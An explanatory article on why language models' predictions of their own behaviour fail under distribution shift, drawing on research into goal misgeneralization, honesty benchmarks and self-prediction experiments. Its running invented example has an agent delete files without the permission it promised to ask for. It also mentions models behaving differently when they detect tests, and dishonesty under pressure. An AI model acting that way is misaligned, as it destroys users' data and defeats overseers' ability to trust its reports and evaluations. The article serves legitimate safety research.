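# When AI models honestly mispredict their own behavior in unfamiliar and deployment situations

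## What a self-prediction is, and how an honest one can be wrong

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about themselves. A self-prediction is a model's answer when someone describes a situation and asks what it would do, or how often it would do it. An observer can check the answer by putting the model in that situation and watching. Self-predictions are often wrong, and a model can get one wrong without intending to mislead.

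Suppose a software company plans to let a model tidy up its file storage. An engineer asks the model whether it would ever delete files without permission, and it answers that it would always ask first. She tests it on fifty short jobs, and it asks every time. Then she gives it the real job, which runs for six hours. Four hundred steps in, with the disk nearly full and her instructions far back in the transcript, the model deletes a folder of test results without asking.

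In that job the model works as an agent, which means it acts over many steps by calling tools. Here the tool is a file manager, but other jobs might use a browser, a code runner or an email account. The model's context is all the text it is given to produce its next output, including the instructions, the conversation, tool results and any stored notes that the surrounding software retrieves. Unlike the six-hour job, the fifty short jobs were a familiar setting, meaning a kind of situation well represented in the model's training or testing. The change is an example of what researchers call a distribution shift, where a model meets different kinds of situation from those it was trained or tested on.

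The model might also have made a broader claim, such as "I am careful with other people's data". This is a self-description, a general account of its tendencies, and people infer self-predictions from it whether or not the model states them.

### Why anyone asks

Asking a model to predict its behavior is useful only when running the model to observe that behavior would be expensive or unsafe. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own short answers. They conceded that these tasks had no practical use, because anyone who wants to know how a model answers a short question can ask it that question.

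Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, a comparison of models' predictions with their behavior on nine evaluations, point out that tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet. They see the gap as especially acute for long tasks, tool use and interactions among several parties, for which tests are expensive to build and behavior is hard to measure faithfully. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes among its priorities for agents benchmarks that narrow the gap between tested and real-world reliability. Until such benchmarks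 exist, a model's forecast of its own behavior looks like an easy substitute, but it is most useful in situations where nobody has been able to check it.

At least one developer explicitly asks its models to predict their own behavior. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training them. As part of honesty and transparency, it asks Claude to try "to accurately predict your own behaviors when asked to do so". Anthropic does not claim that Claude succeeds, and elsewhere in the document it concedes that training may have given its models mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without the models being aware of it. Such a model could sincerely mispredict its own behavior.

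According to the same document, Claude should be calibrated, which means conveying no more confidence than it has and admitting when it does not know. By that standard, "I would always ask first" was a poor answer even before anything went wrong. A better answer would have been "I expect I would ask first, but I have little idea how I behave four hundred steps into a job."

### Honesty and accuracy

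*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes dishonest models from mistaken ones by comparing a model's statement, its belief, and the truth. A model lies when it says something that differs from its belief, intending the listener to accept it. It is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth. A model can therefore be honest but wrong, or know the facts and lie about them.

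In practice, too, a knowledgeable model may not be truthful. Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact figures have probably changed.

People disagree about whether language models have beliefs in the human sense, and Ren and colleagues use a working definition. They ask the model a neutral question three times, with nothing in the prompt that rewards lying, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters. They treat the shared answer as the model's belief if the responses agree, and record that the model has no belief on the matter if the responses conflict.

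The scheme is harder to apply to self-predictions because their truth depends on what the model goes on to do. One of the facts in the MASK test is the US poverty rate in 2020, which does not change, whereas what a model does at step four hundred of a task depends on circumstances that the question may not mention. Neutral questions are also harder to write, because one answer to a question like "would you delete files without permission?" sounds better than the other. So "honest" here means only that a statement reports what the model represents as true, whether or not it is accurate.

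### Scoring a self-prediction

The simplest score is the share of predictions that come true, but it is misleading on its own. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that continues number sequences and produces an even number 80 percent of the time. A forecaster who always says "even", without looking at the sequence, is right equally often. Binder and colleagues therefore count a self-prediction as a success only if it beats the baseline of always guessing the most common answer. The engineer's model shows the same problem, since its prediction "I would ask" was correct fifty times out of fifty in tests where it always asked.

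When the prediction is a rate, better measures are available. For each school or university subject, Blandfort and Pawar measure, for instance, how often a model abandons a correct answer after a user pushes back, and ask the model to predict that rate. They then compute the correlation between predicted and measured rates across subjects, which runs from −1 to +1 and shows whether the model can tell where the behavior is more common. They also compute the signed bias, the average of predicted minus measured rate, which is negative when the model understates the behavior on average.

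Suppose the engineer had asked the model to predict its rate of unapproved deletions in three kinds of job, and had then measured the actual rates. The figures are also invented.

| Kind of job | Predicted | Measured | Predicted minus measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting documents | 0% | 10% | −10 points |
| Cleaning up code | 5% | 15% | −10 points |
| Freeing disk space | 10% | 20% | −10 points |

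The predicted rates average 5 percent and the measured rates average 15 percent. In both sets, the rates differ from their average by −5, 0 and +5 points. The correlation is the sum of the products of these deviations (25 + 0 + 25 = 50) divided by the square root of the product of their summed squares (√(50 × 50) = 50), which gives 1, the highest possible value. The predictions therefore rank the jobs correctly by risk, but each is 10 points too low, so the signed bias is −10 points.

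Predictions can also have no average bias but rank the jobs in the wrong order. If the model had predicted 20, 15 and 10 percent, its errors would have canceled out, giving a bias of zero, but the correlation would have been −1. Which score matters depends on the decision. Choosing which jobs to supervise requires a correct ranking, while the overall rate matters for deciding whether to give the agent any access to the files. A model that answers "never" to everything provides no ranking, and Blandfort and Pawar give such constant predictions a correlation of zero.

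Measured rates are estimates. If the engineer's model skipped the question in 5 percent of short jobs, a sample of fifty would still show no skips about 8 percent of the time (0.95 to the fiftieth power). This noise also lowers correlations, so a low score may reflect the measurement more than the model. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate, for each model and evaluation, the correlation a perfect forecaster could have reached given the noise. They drop cases where the behavior hardly varies or the data are too noisy to rank.

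### Three ways to be wrong

A bad score shows that a prediction failed, but not why. The invented case has three possible explanations, and each would require a different fix.

The model may have had information somewhere in its computation that it sometimes skips the question, and given the reassuring answer anyway. This is dishonesty as Ren and colleagues define it, and more self-knowledge would not fix it.

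An honest self-prediction can also be wrong because the model never had the knowledge. Its answer may have come from text about how AI assistants behave, or from training on a document about how it ought to behave. It is far from settled that models have any special access to their own workings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the evidence as mixed. In one of the negative results it covers, researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assign to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that rates may be especially hard to report because a rate across many situations is not represented in any one pass of computation, whereas a single short answer forms within one pass, where a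 model might learn to read it. This explanation fits their data, but they have not shown that it is the cause.

The remaining possibility is that the model described itself accurately, but the description became false when the situation changed. The model sincerely reported "I ask before deleting," which was a fair summary of its behavior on short jobs but was no longer true by the time it mattered. Sometimes the underlying cause may be goal misgeneralization, where a model competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

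These cases look alike from the outside because the model makes the same prediction and the folder ends up missing in each. Testing the prediction in a familiar setting helps somewhat. If it fails there too, a change of situation cannot be the whole explanation. If it holds there and fails later, staleness is a more likely explanation, but a model that knows nothing about itself could also say "I would ask first" and be right while the tests are easy. Distinguishing misreporting from ignorance is even harder. Blandfort and Pawar varied the incentives in their questions to see whether models were withholding something, and they acknowledge that this cannot fully separate the two.

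### What changes between the question and the act

Four changes matter most for present-day agents: longer tasks, new tools, accumulated context and retraining. The first three change the model's situation but not its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to any input. Retraining changes the weights, often through fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples.

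A model's prediction about a long job can be wrong even if its habits stay constant. Suppose a model asks for approval before 99 in 100 deletions, and each deletion is independent of the others. The chance of at least one unapproved deletion is about 10 percent in a job with ten deletions and 87 percent in a job with 200. The model would be right to say "I nearly always ask", but would probably be wrong to predict that it would get through the longer job without an unapproved deletion. Real lapses are probably not independent, and a model may also grow more careless as a job goes on, which would make lapses more likely.

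A new tool raises a different problem, because the prediction may not have covered it. A model that thinks of deletion as something done to files may not treat a command that overwrites a database as deletion. As context accumulates, the model works from different text than it did in the test, even if the model and its tools are identical. Hours of tool results may now separate the engineer's instruction from the model's next action, or a note from last month may record that she approved a similar deletion. Such memory resembles learning, but the software usually just stores text and puts it back in the context, so clearing the store undoes the effect.

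Retraining is harder to reverse unless the developer has kept the old weights. It can also make predictions wrong about settings that have not changed, because a different model is now acting in them. Even training meant to improve self-prediction can have this effect. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behavior and found that the behavior changed.

In deployment, the changes usually happen together. A six-hour job also has a very full context, so the engineer could not tell from the deleted folder alone whether the job's length or the full context had made the prediction wrong.

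## Theory: why familiar behavior does not settle unfamiliar behavior

In fifty short jobs, the engineer's model asked before every deletion. A model that always asks would do this, but so would one that asks only while its instructions are recent. Short jobs cannot show which kind of model it is, because their instructions are always recent. Much of the relevant theory concerns this kind of ambiguity, and it began with agents far simpler than language models.

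### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level.

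The agent was rewarded for coins and nothing else, so the reward was correct. But on every training level, going right earned the same reward as going to the coin, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues present this as a case of goal misgeneralization.

An agent whose goal misgeneralizes remains competent, unlike one that simply breaks down. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates both kinds of failure in a single agent, which was trained to visit colored spheres in a particular order alongside an expert bot that visited them correctly. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skillfully followed that bot around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties,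 even though it could observe them. The competent failure scored worse, since an agent that is stuck or acts at random usually scores about zero.

Another example from Shah and colleagues resembles the six-hour job. In a small grid world, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. The researchers trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then let it run for 200 steps. After about 25 steps, it had often destroyed all the monsters and no longer needed shields, but it kept collecting them at the expense of apples. The rules and the agent's weights had not changed, but the longer run had brought it into a situation that its training had hardly covered. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which did include stretches without monsters, behaved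 almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes.

### Two descriptions of the same behavior

None of these agents could describe itself, but suppose the CoinRun agent could, and someone asked it after training what it does. "I go for the coin" and "I go right" describe its behavior in the training levels equally well, so training on those levels would not favor learning either description over the other, and the agent could sincerely give the wrong one.

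In some cases it is hard to see how anyone could predict the behavior. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Before that test, the evidence supported "I look for yellow things" and "I look for lines" equally, and the training reward did not favor either.

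The CoinRun agent contained something a little like a self-description. Its training method used an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from each position. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just beside the end wall, so an agent that acted on those estimates would stop there. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The parallel is loose because the critic forecasts reward, not behavior. Still, the actor and the critic had learned different goals from the same levels, and nobody could have seen the difference while the wall was solid.

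*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that can be used to quantify the problem. It calls a goal like "go right" a proxy goal. A level is distinguishing if an agent could pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still fall well short on the true goal. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment. The worrying case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

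Suppose, with invented figures, that α is 1 percent and β is 90 percent. The agent always goes right and sincerely reports "I go for the coin." If the report is false exactly in the levels where going right does not lead to the coin, it is right in 99 percent of training levels and 10 percent of deployment levels. Testing on more training levels would probably not expose the error. A sample of fifty has about a 60 percent chance (0.99 to the fiftieth power) of containing no such level, in which case the report would be right every time.

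Training may not remove the wrong goal, even though 1 percent of levels punish it. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an agent that pursues the proxy goal loses at most 0.01 on average in training. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a process guaranteed only to get within 0.01 of it can end with such an agent. Their theorem does not establish which goal training will tend to favor. In CoinRun, however, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

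A self-description may get even less correction. Rewarding an agent for reaching coins teaches it to reach them, but doesn't penalize a false statement about coins unless somebody compares the statement with the agent's behavior in the rare levels where the two differ.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose looking for those levels deliberately. Their method trains the agent against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward, whereas ordinary training maximizes average reward over a fixed set of levels. They prove that an agent within a small margin of the best result on this objective is within the same margin of the best on any mix of the same levels, including the deployment mix. In their grid-world experiments, agents trained with practical versions of the method misgeneralized less than ordinarily trained agents, but still did so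 sometimes. The method also requires that developers can construct the distinguishing levels and reward the right behavior in them. The engineer could borrow the idea without retraining by testing her model on a few jobs where the instructions are far back in the transcript.

Rewarding good answers about unfamiliar situations runs into the same ambiguity. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine a weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and also has to answer questions about sunshine, which its developers cannot observe. One possible agent reports its best guess, while another reports whatever the evaluators would rate as true. The two give identical answers wherever the evaluators are right, so feedback on those answers cannot distinguish them. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy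 based on feedback about behavior alone is certain to produce an honest agent, even when all the feedback during training is correct. A question about step four hundred of a job that nobody has run is similar to the sunshine question, because developers cannot observe the answer. The theorem concerns idealized agents that act optimally under every shift, and it leaves open the possibility that such training produces an honest agent.

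### What past behavior can rule out

The examples so far show that familiar behavior can mislead, but it must sometimes be informative. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how informative it can be for an observer who sees an agent's decisions and their results but not its internal workings.

They make four main assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, which specifies what would happen if something in the world were changed.
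- The agent is competent in the familiar environment, in the sense that its beliefs about the effects of each decision there match the real effects. They call this grounding.
- It chooses whatever it expects to produce the most utility, a number measuring how good an outcome is.
- The observer knows what the agent counts as utility.

Although these assumptions favor the observer, two agents that satisfy all of them can behave identically in familiar conditions and differently elsewhere. The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The observer wants to know which treatment it would choose for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a particular level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that the AI might have. The models match on everything anyone could observe in ordinary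 patients, including how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure, but differ for patients on the second drug.

| Treatment | Helped, ordinary patients (both models) | Helped with second drug, model 1 | Helped with second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

With either model, the AI prescribes B to ordinary patients. For patients on the second drug, it prescribes B if it has model 1 and A if it has model 2. An observer who sees only ordinary patients therefore can't tell which model the AI has, however much data they collect.

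Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable under a shift if at least one decision would be inferior in every causal model consistent with the data, so the observer can rule it out. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the excluded decision is the dangerous one.

When the shift sets some variable to a known value, their first theorem gives an exact condition for weak predictability. In the medical example, the condition compares one treatment's worst case with the other's best case. Among ordinary patients, 40 percent already have the blood pressure that the second drug produces. Treatment B helps all of them and treatment A helps half, so B would help at least 40 percent of all patients and A at least 20 percent. The observer knows nothing about how the other 60 percent would respond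 once the drug had changed their blood pressure. If A helped all of them and B helped none, A would help 80 percent of all patients and B only 40 percent, so the observer cannot rule out A. The observer cannot rule out B either, because B might help 100 percent and A only 20 percent.

The answer changes if the new situation resembles what the AI has mostly seen. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 percent of ordinary patients already had the relevant blood pressure, and that the treatments worked as well in that group as before. B would then help at least 90 percent of patients on the drug, while A would help at most 55 percent (half of the familiar 90 plus all of the unfamiliar 10). The observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A. With these success rates, the same is true whenever the familiar group exceeds two thirds of patients.

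Prediction is harder when the observer knows less about the shift. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows which variables will change but nothing about how, no past data can rule out any decision. Some information from the new setting, such as the characteristics of the new patients, can help, although it was not enough in their example. Watching the agent in several environments also narrows the range of causal models it might have. A job longer than any the engineer has tested falls somewhere between these cases, because she knows that the transcript will be long but not what it will contain.

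Goal misgeneralization undermines the assumption that the observer knows the agent's utility. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that has learned a proxy for the intended measure of health. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to that measure, past behavior places no limit on what the AI will prefer under the shift. If the observer can assume that the proxy and the measure usually agree, past behavior places some limits, but looser ones than if the observer knew the AI's utility. Real language models may also be less consistent than the idealized agents in the theorems, and relaxing the assumptions of competence or rationality weakens the observer's predictions.

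A model that predicts its behavior from records of what it did in the past, or from what people have written about it, is an observer of this kind, so its predictions about new situations have the same limits as the engineer's.

### Simulating instead of describing

However, a model need not be in the observer's position, because the weights answering the question are the same weights that will produce its behavior. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model might answer a question about itself. It could retrieve a stored fact, such as "I am careful with files," or it could simulate itself by internally computing the response it would give and then getting the answer from that response.

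Self-simulation would largely avoid the problem of the coin. If an agent could run its own policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, on an imagined level with the coin at the left, it would correctly predict that it would go right. This would work even if the agent had never seen such a level and its stored self-description was "I go for the coin." Its predictions would also stay up to date after retraining, because it would run the simulations with its new weights. This is the best reason to hope that self-predictions could stay accurate under a distribution shift.

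Researchers disagree about whether current models predict their own behavior by simulating themselves. Binder and colleagues proposed self-simulation to explain why the models in their experiments predicted their own short answers better than other models predicted those answers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rival explanation, that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. It also describes a test, similar to the coin problem, in which researchers gave models scenarios where two decision rules applied equally well and asked which rule they would use. The models did only slightly better than chance.

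Even a model that can simulate itself needs to know the state it will act in. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines one form of introspection as directly computing some property of a model's policy in a given state. For a short question, the state is the question itself, which the person asking can supply. At step 400 of a file-cleaning job, the state includes the contents of the disk, the output of every earlier command and the model's own previous choices. The person asking cannot include these in the question because they do not exist yet.

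*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly failed to estimate what they would have decided had their situation been different. The paper's remedy was to let a model call a copy of itself with a controlled prompt and see what the copy decided. Because the copy receives the actual input, the model gets a real answer instead of an estimate. This works well when the alternative situation fits in a prompt. For a six-hour job, the copy would have to run the whole job, which the engineer hoped to avoid by asking the model.

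Limited computation is a further obstacle to self-prediction. A model produces each word or so of output in a single pass, which allows only a limited amount of computation. A short answer may form within one pass, but it is hard to see how several hundred actions could, when each depends on the result of the one before. Blandfort and Pawar's retraining results are consistent with this, since training on single prompts improved models' predictions about single prompts but not about general tendencies.

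A model can get around the limit by writing out the imagined job step by step. *Me, Myself, and π* forbids written reasoning so that models have to answer directly instead of simulating themselves. But a model that writes out a simulation has to invent the tool results, and these can mislead it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) discusses a known problem called auto-suggestive delusion. Suppose a model is trained on the records of an expert trader who has private information and always makes a profit. The records do not contain the private information, so the model buys or sells at random when it imitates the trader. It still predicts a profit every time, because every trade in the records was profitable. Similarly, a model that imagines itself deleting a folder might infer that the folder was safe to delete, because the people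 in its training text had usually checked before deleting one.

Douglas and colleagues also identify a problem called predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model's choices reflect a forecast of how other agents would continue rather than how it would continue itself. In their example game, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever comes next, and any other sequence loses. The model is trained on players who choose at random, of whom one in eight opens with a diamond and wins, and one in four opens with a heart and wins. Asked to play like a winner, the model therefore opens with a diamond only a third of the time.

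Yet if the model did open with a diamond, it would pick two more and win every time, because every winner who opened with a diamond continued that way. Although the model fits its training data perfectly, its implicit forecast of success after a diamond is the random players' rate of 25 percent, while its own rate would be 100 percent.

Retraining a model on its own play gradually corrects the error. If we apply Douglas and colleagues' definition of retraining to this game, the share of diamond openings rises from a third to a half, then to two thirds and then to four fifths. They prove that repeated retraining leads to optimal play in the limit, and confirmed the improvement in small simulated games. Developers already train chatbots on the chatbots' own outputs, so today's models may have less of this problem than a pure text predictor would. But this training can only correct a model's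 expectations about the kinds of situations it covers, which may not include six-hour jobs.

### Evidence from language models

Most of the demonstrations above involve small games, and critics can reasonably ask whether goal misgeneralization matters for language models. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, judged the empirical evidence "currently weak" after surveying the literature and interviewing six AI researchers. She found only demonstrations, some with crude differences between training and test, and no case of real-world harm. She also pointed out that researchers can observe only behavior, so they could not establish that a system had learned a wrong goal rather than a rule of thumb that stopped working. They also often struggled to tell a wrong goal from a lack of ability.

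Shah and colleagues had already included a mild example involving a language model. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates an arithmetic expression after asking the user for the values of two unknown variables. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The ten examples had fit both the rule "I ask for the values I am missing" and the rule "I always ask at least one question".

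It is unclear whether their more worrying case is an example of goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from innocuous questions and carried this over to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded such advice directly. In that case the feedback was flawed, and the model generalized from it correctly. Shah and colleagues left open how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice, since they had designed many of their examples to produce it.

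Some later works extend the theory more than the evidence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran their 2025 experiments in grid worlds, and Bengio and colleagues still illustrated the problem in 2026 with an agent that ignores a relocated coin. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how autonomous language-model systems fail, applies the theory directly to agents. It argues that training on feedback may reward the appearance of a correct result, and that over a long task even a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many actions before anyone notices. Both claims are plausible, but the first describes a flawed reward, which is a different problem from learning the wrong goal from a correct reward. The survey also considers grading an agent's individual steps, but the evidence for that approach comes mainly from mathematical reasoning and does not show that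 it would catch an agent pursuing the wrong objective throughout a long task.

Experiments in which models misbehave as agents but not in chat are closer to what critics asked for, although a wrong goal is only one possible explanation for the difference. The dispute about goals matters less for self-predictions, because a distribution shift is enough to make a self-description false, and Hadshar accepts that such shifts are very widely documented in AI systems. The engineer's prediction fails if her model asks only while its instructions are recent, whether or not that behavior counts as a goal.

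## Controlled tests in familiar settings: predicting one's own short answers

Theory doesn't settle whether a language model can work out what it would do by simulating itself. This is easiest to test with a single short answer, because an observer can collect the answer in seconds and compare it with the model's prediction. Many later tests build on experiments that Binder and colleagues published in 2024. The models they tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B) are now old, but researchers in 2026 still use the method.

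### Asking about an answer the model has not given

Binder and colleagues gave a model prompts such as "What is the next country: France, Japan, Portugal?" and recorded its answers. In a separate conversation, they asked the model what the second character of its response would be if it received the same prompt. If the model had answered "Somalia", the correct prediction was "o".

The model had to predict a property of its answer because predicting the answer itself would have been too easy: it could have ignored the hypothetical wording and just responded to the prompt. Other properties included the first word, whether a number would be even, and whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to reply without written reasoning, so it could not write out the answer first and then identify the property.

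Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 of these questions, taking the correct answers from the model's own recorded behavior. The questions came from six datasets, and the researchers held out six others for testing. The test prompts were new, but the properties were the same and the datasets were often similar to those used in training. For example, a model trained to predict the second character of its completions of Wikipedia sentences might be tested on predicting the second character of the animal it would name next in a list.

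Training raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on the held-out datasets from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. These figures are hard to compare with chance because the average mixes questions that have two possible answers with questions that have dozens. Before training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Afterward, GPT-4o beat that baseline on some properties but not others, such as the third word of its response.

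Part of the rise may come from models learning to answer the hypothetical questions instead of refusing, rather than from self-knowledge. Untrained models refused about half of these questions, and Binder and colleagues scored refusals as wrong predictions.

### A second model as the control

The trained model had seen thousands of examples of its own behavior, and it might have learned patterns from them just as an outsider would. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same examples and had it predict the first model's answers to new prompts. For instance, they trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 70B's answers. If Llama still predicted its own answers better, it presumably had information about itself that an outside observer could not get from the examples. Researchers call this privileged access.

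Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama with only 31.8 percent. The researchers reversed the roles in case GPT-4o was simply bad at the task. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 percent accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6 percent. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2 percent after about 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself, which Binder and colleagues attribute to its weaker general abilities.

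They also tested whether models could predict how likely their various answers were. Suppose a model that is asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. If it predicted these odds accurately, it would give "a" as the second character 70 percent of the time. The training examples contained only the model's top answer to each prompt, so they gave no direct information about the odds. Even so, when Llama continued lists of animals, self-prediction training cut its average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points. A different model trained on the same examples to predict Llama's answers had an average error of 21.3 points. Llama had no clear advantage over the other model on some other properties, including which multiple-choice option Llama would pick.

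### Changing the behavior

Another experiment tested whether a model's self-predictions become outdated when its behavior changes. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers that another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had given to ordinary prompts, none of which asked the model about itself. The fine-tuning also changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts. In the researchers' illustration, a model that used to continue the list of countries with "Somalia" now says "China". A model relying on a memorized picture of its old behavior would still predict "o" as the second character, while one with up-to-date self-knowledge would predict "h".

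On prompts where GPT-4o's behavior had changed, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent of the time. Its predictions had moved toward the new behavior, although nobody had trained it to predict that behavior. But it was still wrong about its new behavior almost two-thirds of the time. Assuming that no prediction could match both the old and the new answer, about 43 percent matched neither. Results were similar for GPT-4 and weaker for GPT-3.5.

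Binder and colleagues regard this as indirect evidence of privileged access. They argue that another model trained on the same 1,000 examples would probably not have changed in the same way, but they did not test an outside model's predictions here. The retraining also used only a thirtieth as many examples as the original self-prediction training. With more examples, models lost their ability to predict themselves. Early tests suggested that mixing self-prediction questions into the retraining would reduce this loss.

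### Where self-prediction failed

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict features of their own longer responses: whether a film review would be positive, what they would name the main character of a story, and how long a response would be. Most models did no better than guessing the most common answer. A limit on how much a model can simulate in a single pass would explain these failures.

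Llama 70B, however, had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting its own sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5 percent of the time, well above the 50 percent baseline, but GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, predicted Llama's behavior with 76.5 percent accuracy. An engineer is more likely to care whether a model gives way under pressure than what the second character of its answer will be.

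Training in self-prediction did not consistently improve other kinds of self-knowledge either. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, GPT-4o scored 0.47 before training and 0.48 after. A control version, trained on similar tasks that did not require self-prediction, scored 0.49. The score on one task rose from 0.26 to 0.41, but that task closely resembled the training questions. This fits the narrow gains in Blandfort and Pawar's retraining experiments.

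### Describing a habit learned in training

Binder's models needed training to answer questions about themselves, but some fine-tuned models can describe a new behavior without being trained to do so. Betley, Bao and colleagues showed this in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) by fine-tuning models on examples of a behavior. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that a model trained on insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure".

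A model fine-tuned on unsafe code may not have to examine its own behavior to report that it writes such code. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, suggest that its original training text may already have linked unsafe code with people's reports of writing dangerous code. Fine-tuning on the code could then make such reports more likely too.

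*Can LLMs Introspect?* describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) that this explanation does not easily cover. They trained models to make decisions using a randomly generated weight for each feature of a case, and the models then reported those weights accurately. The models could not have learned these weights from ordinary text. However, Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been recalling knowledge stored during training rather than observing their decisions as they made them.

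A model can acquire such a self-description through a very small internal change. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a rank-1 adapter, a tiny set of added weights, was enough. Adding a single fixed vector to the model's internal activations reproduced the whole effect. The paper also found that the representations involved were domain-specific, which is evidence against a general ability to inspect one's own behavior.

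A stored self-description can be accurate but of little help in predicting a model's behavior after a distribution shift. A model trained on insecure code may correctly call its code insecure, but nobody could tell from that how it would behave if given an email account.

### The dispute over privileged access

Song and colleagues also objected that Binder's control did not account for how similar the models were. Llama 70B and GPT-4o are very different, and a close relative of Llama might have predicted Llama's answers as well as Llama itself did.

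Their grammar experiment controlled for this. Its 21 open models included versions of the same model that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of another such version. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A simpler test, in which models chose between two possible next words, also gave no evidence of privileged access.

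These results do not directly contradict Binder's. Song and colleagues did not fine-tune their models, and Binder's models also predicted themselves poorly before fine-tuning. Song and colleagues accept that larger, closed models might succeed where theirs failed.

A model's advantage in predicting its own answers could come from inside information or from the fact that no other model resembles it as closely as it resembles itself. Someone who only wants an accurate forecast may not care which. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* accepts that models are better at modeling themselves than other models and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned concepts, but does not treat it as evidence that models are aware of how they process information. *Can LLMs Introspect?* similarly concludes that self-simulation would count as privileged access but would not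 require a model to monitor its own internal states.

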